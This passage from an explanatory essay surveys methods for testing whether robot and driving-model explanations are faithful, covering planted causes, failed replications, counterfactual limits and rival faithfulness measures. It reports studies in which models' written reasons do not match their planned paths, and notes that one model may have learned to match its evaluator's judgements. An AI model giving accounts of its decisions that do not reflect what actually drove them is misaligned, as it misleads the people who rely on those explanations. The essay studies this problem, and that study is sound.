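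A counterfactual explanation can be true even if the text has no influence on the path. "If the pedestrian had not been there, I would have driven on" is a claim about the pedestrian, so the way to test it is to remove the pedestrian. Manalu and colleagues ran this kind of test on three of the models. They edited the camera pictures to erase objects the model had named, along with their shadows and reflections, using 104 to 164 objects per model. The new text no longer treated the erased object as present, but the new path did not always match the new text. They give examples of this mismatch but do not report how often it happened. Erasing objects that the text had not named would be a useful control.

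Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, instead used an image generator to add hazards (fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists) to 66 driving scenes. Another language model, Gemini, judged whether the driving model's text and path each responded appropriately, and whether the text correctly attributed the response to the hazard.

| Model | Text responds | Path responds | Both, with the right reason |
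|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for consistent reasoning | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained to match expert reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained for accurate paths | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues describe the first result as 1.6 times that of Alpamayo-1.5, but with 66 scenes this is about five successes against three. The last column also combines driving skill with faithfulness. A model that misses the fire, drives on and does not mention it is a dangerous driver, but its explanation may be faithful. In at least two-thirds of the scenes, neither Alpamayo-1.5's text nor its path responded. Only the scenes in which one responded without the other count against its explanations.

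The best-performing model was trained using a program that scored whether its scene description, reasons and path were consistent. In about 20,000 German driving scenes, 61% of its outputs passed every check, compared with 43% for the model trained only for accurate paths. But Gemini both labelled the scoring program's training data and judged the final results, so the model may partly have learned to match Gemini's judgements. Foutter and colleagues add that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it, because a model can choose its action in some other way and still write reasons that fit.

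*Do What You Say* (2025) defines a faithfulness gap as a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. Such a gap can occur even when the plan truthfully describes the robot's decision, for example when the robot plans to lift a cup and then drops it.

### Planting a cause in a trained controller

Anyone can read the rules in a behaviour tree, in ARI's greeting program or in the PR2's program for crossing gaps. A trained network has no such readable rules, but a tester can arrange its training so that one cause of its behaviour is known. Love and colleagues describe this approach under the name "controlled synthetic data check". For the doorway, it might work as follows:

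1. Choose two harmless cues, such as a yellow sticker on the door frame and a blue mat beside the door.
2. Create 2,000 simulated approaches in which the robot stops whenever the sticker is there and drives through whenever it is not. Vary the mat, the lighting and the door's angle independently of the sticker, so that none of them predicts a stop.
3. Train one controller on these approaches. Train a second on approaches in which the mat determines the stop and the sticker is irrelevant.
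4. Check what each controller learned by adding and removing each cue separately in new scenes.
5. Show both controllers scenes that contain both cues, and ask the method to explain each stop.

Step 4 is essential because the training data do not guarantee that the network learned the intended rule. For instance, it may respond to the sticker's shadow, and would then fail to respond to a sticker in different lighting. Without step 4, the tester would wrongly reject an explanation that named the shadow.

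The second controller helps detect lucky guesses. A language model given a picture of a corridor with a bright yellow sticker may name the sticker as the cause just because it looks out of place. In step 5, both controllers have the same pictures but different true causes, so an explanation based only on the picture must be wrong for at least one of them.

A tester can also rule out a cause by withholding information during training. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a dataset of about 50,000 driving samples that separates the pictures, the written reasoning and the background data (the car's current motion, recent movements and route). They trained versions of the same models with different parts missing. Leaving out the reasoning barely changed the quality of the planned paths, while leaving out the background data reduced it sharply. A version trained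 on background data alone planned at least as well as one that also had pictures and reasoning.

This version is useful for testing explanation methods because it cannot have braked for a pedestrian that appeared only in the pictures, so any method that gives the pedestrian as the reason is wrong. The results are less informative about how the complete models reason. Manalu and colleagues point out that comparing separately trained models does not show whether any one model's path depends on what it writes.

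### From planted causes to natural ones

A planted sticker is an easy cause to find because it acts alone, nearly always works, and has a clear boundary and a name. A natural stop may depend on several objects that are all needed, or on a gradual effect, such as the robot slowing as the light fades. The tester can make the planted cases harder, for example with a sticker that matters only when the door is half open, or one that the robot passes ten seconds before it stops. If recovery drops sharply on these cases, the score for the simple sticker is weak evidence of how well the method explains ordinary decisions.

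The result also depends on which causes the method can represent. Remman and Lekkas's search places virtual obstacles, so it might do well when the planted cause is a box but could never identify a sticker. A search over a behaviour tree's causal model can only identify variables that somebody included in the model. Testers tend to plant causes that they and the method can already describe, which makes the method look better than it would on causes nobody has thought of.

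Some causes may be harder to explain than others, even for the same model. In an income-prediction task, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that highly misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the related question changed the person's education as when it did not. Changing their sex, race or age made almost no difference. The paper suggests that models are worst at describing how they use the details that matter most to the task. If the same is true of robots, a method could recover an artificial cue every time and still do badly on obstacles and free space, which a navigation controller uses constantly.

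Training on planted data also produces a different controller from the one in the building. A tester can reduce this difference by briefly training a copy of the real controller on the sticker, which preserves most of its ordinary behaviour. The copy will then stop for the sticker and perhaps still for the rubber strip on the threshold. A method that correctly identifies the sticker may still identify the box as the cause when the robot stops for the strip.

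## What a failed or successful replication shows

A replication, a run in which the robot acts in the altered scene, can fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation being tested. Suppose the explanation is that a box in the corridor caused the robot to stop at the threshold. The tester removes the box, and the robot still stops there in nine of ten runs. Under the written plan, this result refutes the explanation, but the tester may have left a chair in the doorway, or the robot may have been using stored data about an obstacle that was no longer there.

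### Diagnosing a failed replication

The tester can find the reason in three steps, without driving the robot again.

1. Feed the sensor readings recorded at the moment of the stop to the controller offline, and compare its answer with the command in the log.
2. Compare those readings with the altered input, which contains the readings the tester expected with the box gone.
3. Measure the real scene, copy the measurements into the simulator and rerun it there.

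| Controller's answer to the recorded readings | Recorded readings and altered input | Measured scene in simulation | Likely reason for the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Match | The robot stops | The explanation is false |
| Stop | Differ by more than the plan allows | The robot stops, but drives through once the tester corrects the difference | The tester built the scene badly |
| Drive, although the log shows a command to stop | Match | The robot stops only if it starts with the physical robot's memory | Hidden state |
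| Sometimes stop, sometimes drive | Match | The robot stops with some random seeds and not with others | Chance |
| Drive, and the log shows the same command | Match | The robot drives through | Sim-to-real gap, such as a slipping wheel |

Some results fit none of these rows. For example, if the rubber strip caused the stop but the simulator omits the strip, the controller outputs "stop" when given the recorded readings, yet the simulated robot drives through. The tester should trust the offline result, because it comes from the real controller and real readings. The next step is to replace one sensor's readings at a time. If the controller still outputs "stop" with laser readings from an empty doorway, but outputs "drive" with a floor-sensor reading from ordinary floor, the floor sensor's reading triggered the stop.

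The same steps could have tested why the turning speed fluctuated in the first TurtleBot3 test. Remman and Lekkas attributed this to differences between the room and the simulator. The controller has no memory, so hidden state was not the cause. But they trained it with soft actor-critic, and such controllers can either draw their actions partly at random or always take the preferred one. They do not say which setting they used, so random draws could also have caused the fluctuation. Feeding the recorded scans to the controller with the randomness off would help to separate the two causes. Smooth turning speeds would suggest that the random draws were responsible, while jumpy ones would suggest that the scans were.

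### When blaming the scene becomes illegitimate

No physical scene matches the altered input exactly, so a tester who believes an explanation can always find a fault in the scene to blame for a failed replication. Blaming the scene is legitimate if the mismatch exceeds a tolerance that the tester wrote down before the runs. The tester should then correct the scene without looking at the controller's response, repeat the test and report both sets of runs.

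The tester has to inspect the scene in the same way after a success. A tester who measures the scene only after failures will discard badly built scenes that did not produce the foil but keep those that happened to produce it.

Excusing failed tests and repeating them also makes a false explanation more likely to pass by chance. Suppose a false explanation has a 20% chance of passing a weak test. If the tester blames each failure on the scene and allows up to two more attempts, the chance that it passes at least once rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

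Another way to defend an explanation after a failed replication is to add conditions to it. For example, someone may say that the robot would have gone through without the box if the lights had been brighter and the door fully open. That may be true, but the original explanation was that the robot would have gone through if only the box had been removed. The version with added conditions is a new explanation and needs new runs.

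Sometimes the controller returns the foil for the exact altered input but not for readings a centimetre or two away. The explanation is then true for that input but false for nearly every scene a person could build. A tester should report both results, and count the explanation as failed if somebody gave it as advice about moving boxes.

A failed replication refutes one explanation and counts as one failure in the method's validity rate. It does not invalidate the whole method. Jacovi and Goldberg object to the habit of rejecting explanation methods because of a single counter-example.

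### How far a success extends

If the robot crosses in all ten altered runs and in none of the others, the tester has good evidence about this box in this doorway with this version of the controller. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that one case can disprove a general claim about a model's reasoning, but proving it would take a very large number of cases or even every possible input.

A controller's behaviour can change sharply from one situation to another. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated agent to reach a goal in a small world of four connected rooms. It usually succeeded when it started in the room where it had trained, and usually failed when it started in another. Successful runs from the training room, however many, would not have revealed those failures.

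To find out how far an explanation holds, the tester has to vary the scene. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* warns against variations too distant from the original case, because they test something other than the explanation. In its example, taken from earlier work, a language model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Whether the model will think a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill depends on its belief about dollar bills, which the explanation did not cover. For the doorway, a slightly wider opening or a different box would be a fair variation, but a staircase would be unfair because the robot may have a separate rule for stairs.

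A replication may also succeed only for the first action, as when the TurtleBot3 set off forwards as predicted but then drove around the boxes.

A successful replication also does not show that the controller is right about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model describes only the model, which may reach its predictions by a different process from the one that produces the phenomenon. Their caution about scientific models also applies to robots. Even if a robot would have driven on had the floor been less shiny, it does not follow that shiny floors are slippery.

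### Two controllers that pass the same test

A passed test does not show how the controller reaches its decision. One controller might measure the free width of a doorway and stop if it is less than 80 cm, while another stops if anything stands in the opening. If a 30 cm box stands in a 100 cm doorway, only 70 cm is free, so both controllers stop. Neither would stop if the box were removed.

| Scene | Controller that measures the free width | Controller that looks for any object |
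|---|---|---|
| Box at the left edge | Stops | Stops |
| Box removed | Drives through | Drives through |
| Box at the right edge (sham change) | Stops | Stops |
| Broom handle at the left edge | Drives through | Stops |

The explanation "If the box had not been there, I would have gone through" is true of both controllers, and both pass the whole planned test. Testing with a broom handle reveals a difference between them, but there will always be other controllers that behave identically in every scene anyone has tried.

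Two controllers could work differently yet produce the same output for every possible input, so no test of behaviour could distinguish them. For example, one might calculate the free width, while the other looks up each set of readings in a table of stored answers.

### Several true explanations of one decision

Remman and Lekkas's search found 100 altered scenes that would have made the TurtleBot3 turn right, and all 100 explanations could be true at once. Likewise, the doorway robot might have gone through if the box had been absent, if the doorway had been two metres wide, or if an engineer had set a smaller safety margin. Confirming one such explanation is therefore no evidence against the others.

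A successful replication does not show that the box was the only cause, or which true explanation to give. That choice depends on what the listener can do with the answer. A cleaner can move a box but cannot widen a doorway, and an engineer may care most about the safety margin.

### Why a rerun does not replay the past

The explanation is about a particular stop, say at 10.15 on Tuesday, but the tester's runs take place on Thursday. They show what the robot does when somebody removes the box, and the tester infers from them what it would have done on Tuesday without the box.

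The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) associates with seeing, doing and imagining. Observing that robots tend to stop near boxes belongs to the first level, and removing a box to see what happens, which is an intervention, belongs to the second. The third level concerns what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with medicine. A trial can show whether a treatment works in general, but checking whether it would have worked for Alice, who did not take it, would require observing her in an alternative reality where she did.

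Pearl showed that two systems can give identical results in every experiment and still differ at the third level of his causal hierarchy, counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) retells his example of betting on a fair coin. The same arithmetic applies to a robot that stops in half of its runs, whether or not the box is there. Suppose a hidden coin toss determines whether the robot stops in each run, in one of two ways.

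| Hidden coin | Same effect in both scenes: with box / without box | Opposite effects: with box / without box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads (50%) | Stops / stops | Stops / drives |
| Tails (50%) | Drives / drives | Drives / stops |
| Share of runs that end in a stop | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| After a stop with the box there, would the robot have driven without it? | No | Yes |

On Tuesday the robot stopped with the box in place, so the coin must have landed heads. If the coin has the same effect with and without the box, the robot would have stopped even if the box hadn't been there, and the explanation is false. If it has opposite effects, the robot would have gone through without the box, and the explanation is true.

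Reruns cannot distinguish the two cases, because every run brings a new coin toss and nobody can run the robot with and without the box on the same toss. After 1,000 runs of each scene, the tester would expect about 500 stops in each, whichever way the coin works. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this result, the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that data from one level of the hierarchy are almost never enough to answer all the questions at the levels above.

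### How much the gap matters

Half-and-half behaviour is the worst case. Counterfactual explanations usually predict a large change, and then reruns narrow the possibilities a great deal. Suppose the robot stops in 80% of runs with the box and crosses in 90% of runs without it, and that Tuesday's stop was an ordinary run of the original scene. Imagine a list of all the hidden circumstances that might affect a run, such as sensor noise and battery charge. In 80% of them the robot stops with the box there, and in 90% it crosses without it. These shares add up to 170%, so at least 70% of the circumstances must belong to both groups. The chance that a robot that stopped would otherwise have crossed is therefore at least

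(0.8 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.875

The true figure is between 87.5% and 100%. For the coin, the same formula gives limits of 0 and 100%, so we can learn nothing about Tuesday from the runs. If the robot always stops with the box and always crosses without it, both limits are 100%. We calculated these limits as if the rates were known exactly, but rates from ten runs are only rough estimates.

In *Probabilities of causation*, Pearl connects this kind of probability with the legal standard that a defendant's action must be "more probable than not" the cause of the damage. A lower limit of 87.5% would meet that standard.

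An extra assumption can narrow a wide range of possible answers to one. Researchers who study sequences of decisions often assume counterfactual stability, which *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes as the idea that the outcome stays the same unless the change makes some alternative relatively more likely. Removing the box leaves the coin-toss robot's odds even, so under this assumption the robot would have stopped anyway. That answer comes from the assumption, and no experiment could confirm it. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) adopts a class of models with this property because the data may not determine the answer without further assumptions.

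*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that limits calculated without such assumptions are often very wide and widen further over several steps. If each of ten steps has between a 90% and a 100% chance of going as predicted, the chance for the whole sequence is between 35% and 100%. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Where the altered history repeats the recorded state and action, its calculation remains exact, and the next state is the recorded one. In the doorway case, the tester can therefore keep everything before the box came into view as it was recorded.

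Bareinboim and colleagues note that the statistician Philip Dawid has doubted whether third-level questions are meaningful. A tester who shares his doubts can report only what the robot does when somebody removes the box. For most practical purposes, that result is more useful than a third-level answer, because the person who asked usually wants to know what to do next time.

### When a recorded seed is enough

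Bareinboim and colleagues observe that anyone who knows a system's mechanism can calculate its counterfactuals directly. Testers seldom know the mechanism of the physical world, but they have the robot's program.

A deterministic controller always returns the same action for the same input and memory. If the explanation concerns only the controller's next action and gives the altered input in full, a single query shows what the controller would have done at the time.

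If the controller draws random numbers, the tester needs the recorded seed and the controller's internal state. The program then draws the same numbers again, and the tester can see from how it uses them whether the coin has the same or opposite effects in the two scenes. This works only if the altered run uses each number for the same purpose as the original run.

If an event took place in a simulator, a seed that controls all the randomness can settle the whole question, including whether the robot would have reached the next room. A seed can't do this for a physical event, because no seed generated the wheel slip or lamp flicker. The log also contains no readings from behind the box, so nobody knows exactly what noise the laser would have picked up there. A simulator that uses the same noise with and without the box assumes that the hidden randomness works the same way in both scenes.

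A deterministic controller does not solve this either, because it removes randomness only from the decision. The readings it would have received from the second step on still depend on the floor, the motors and the people nearby. For a physical robot, the recorded state and seed can therefore establish what the controller would have commanded for a given input, but not whether the robot would have got through the doorway.

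### True explanations that do not help people

Even a true explanation may not improve people's understanding. Frost and colleagues showed people videos of their four-room agent and then asked about its behaviour from a different starting room. To make what they call counterfactual trajectories, they paused the agent at a random moment, used a second program to steer it to an unusual place, and then let the agent continue on its own. These videos show what the agent would do if it were in that place. They are true of the agent because they show its own actions in a place it could reach.

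Each person watched ten videos. In one task, they then picked the agent's real behaviour from three options. Those who had seen counterfactual trajectories were right 36.38% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. Each group had only ten people, who answered ten questions each. On about 100 independent questions, pure guessing would do at least this well roughly a third of the time.

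| Videos people saw | Picked the real behaviour (10 people per group) | Predicted success or failure (17 to 21 people per group) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual trajectories | 36% | 69% |
| Moments when the agent strongly preferred one action | 15% | 64% |
| Random runs | 4% | 63% |

The two comparison groups did much worse than guessing in the first task. Their videos were also genuine recordings, but they misled participants by showing the agent only from the room where it usually succeeded. Frost and colleagues noticed that participants tended to assume that an agent that did well in one situation would do well everywhere. In the second task, the differences between the groups were not significant.

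Frost and colleagues recruited their participants online and caution that these participants probably had little experience with trained agents. They suggest that developers with more time might benefit more. The study is too small to show how useful counterfactual trajectories are, but it shows that users' poor predictions do not prove an explanation is unfaithful.

Users performing well with an explanation doesn't prove that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning. A robot that gave a fluent reason before every successful trip and a clumsy one before every failure would help its users in the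 same way.

Studies that ask people to predict a robot's behaviour come closer to testing faithfulness than studies that measure how well people do their jobs. Prediction studies need a comparison group that doesn't get the explanation, and a check on whether people understood it. Testing the robot directly requires neither.

### Does faithfulness require matching internals?

The usual tests of faithfulness examine only what a model does, although Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by reference to the model's true reasoning process. They identify an assumption that would justify such tests, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They say researchers already rely on this assumption, and leave the debate about its validity for later. The controller that calculates its answers and the one that looks them up in a table contradict the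 assumption, because they always act alike but reason differently.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, accept the definition of faithfulness but argue that the tests for it measure only self-consistency. These tests edit a language model's input and check whether its answers still fit its explanation. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because different parts of the model may produce the answer and the explanation. When they compared existing tests on 11 language models and five tasks, the tests gave different results for the same models and data.

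Their objection is especially relevant to a robot that uses a separate language model to explain its actions. The language model might correctly identify the box as the cause just because robots usually stop for boxes. The explanation would then pass the doorway test even though the language model had no access to the controller.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define what it means for an explanation to match a model's internals. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the activity in the model's successive layers. "The robot measures the free width and compares it with 80 cm" is explanatorily faithful only if a signal inside the network tracks the free width. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*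 (2026) takes a similar position.

Looking inside the system may not produce a single answer, however. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post about a toy neural network, describes a search for the part of the network responsible for its behaviour. The test copies one part's activity from one run into another and checks whether the behaviour follows. Several candidate parts scored perfectly on sufficiency for the behaviour, and several on necessity. Further tests on the rest of the network narrowed the candidates to one set of neurons, but not to one set of connections among them. Similarly, Parcalabescu and Frank say that even with full access to a model, it is unclear how much the workings behind an answer can differ from those behind its explanation before the explanation stops being faithful.

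On the other side, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* judges explanations by how well they help an observer predict behaviour. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) also take behaviour as the standard in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, but argue that "faithful" is too unspecific to test until the tester decides what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on that claim and how to combine the results. They studied explanations that highlight or score parts of an input, and suggest that a similar analysis may extend to counterfactual explanations.

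The choice of measure can reverse the verdict on an explanation. Suppose either the box or the rubber strip would be enough to stop the robot, and the explanation names only the box. Comprehensiveness, one of the measures that Shanklin and colleagues examine, involves removing what the explanation names. With the box gone, the robot still stops because of the strip, so the explanation scores badly. Sufficiency, another of these measures, involves keeping what the explanation names and removing the rest. The robot stops because of the box, so the explanation scores well.

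Shanklin and colleagues conclude from eight such measures that researchers largely share one standard, the model's behaviour, but differ over how to specify it. However, their framework includes only measures that compare the model's outputs for different inputs, which rules out any measure of internal agreement. Their analysis therefore explains disagreements among behavioural tests better than it answers Parcalabescu and Frank.

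Much of the dispute disappears once it is clear what the explanation claims. "If the box had not been there, I would have gone through" is a claim about behaviour, so it doesn't need evidence about the network's layers. It is true of both the controller that measures the free width and the one that checks for any object. "I stopped because I judged the gap too narrow" describes a step in the decision, and it is false of the controller that checks for any object, even though that controller passes every run in the plan.

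Which claim matters depends on how the explanation will be used. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of American lenders, who must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. The rules require those reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered, and are partly meant to help applicants improve. A person who wants to get a delivery robot through the door likewise needs to know what will happen when the box is gone, and runs in the corridor can show that. An engineer who plans to lower the limit on the free width from 80 cm to 60 cm needs to know whether the controller measures the free width at all.
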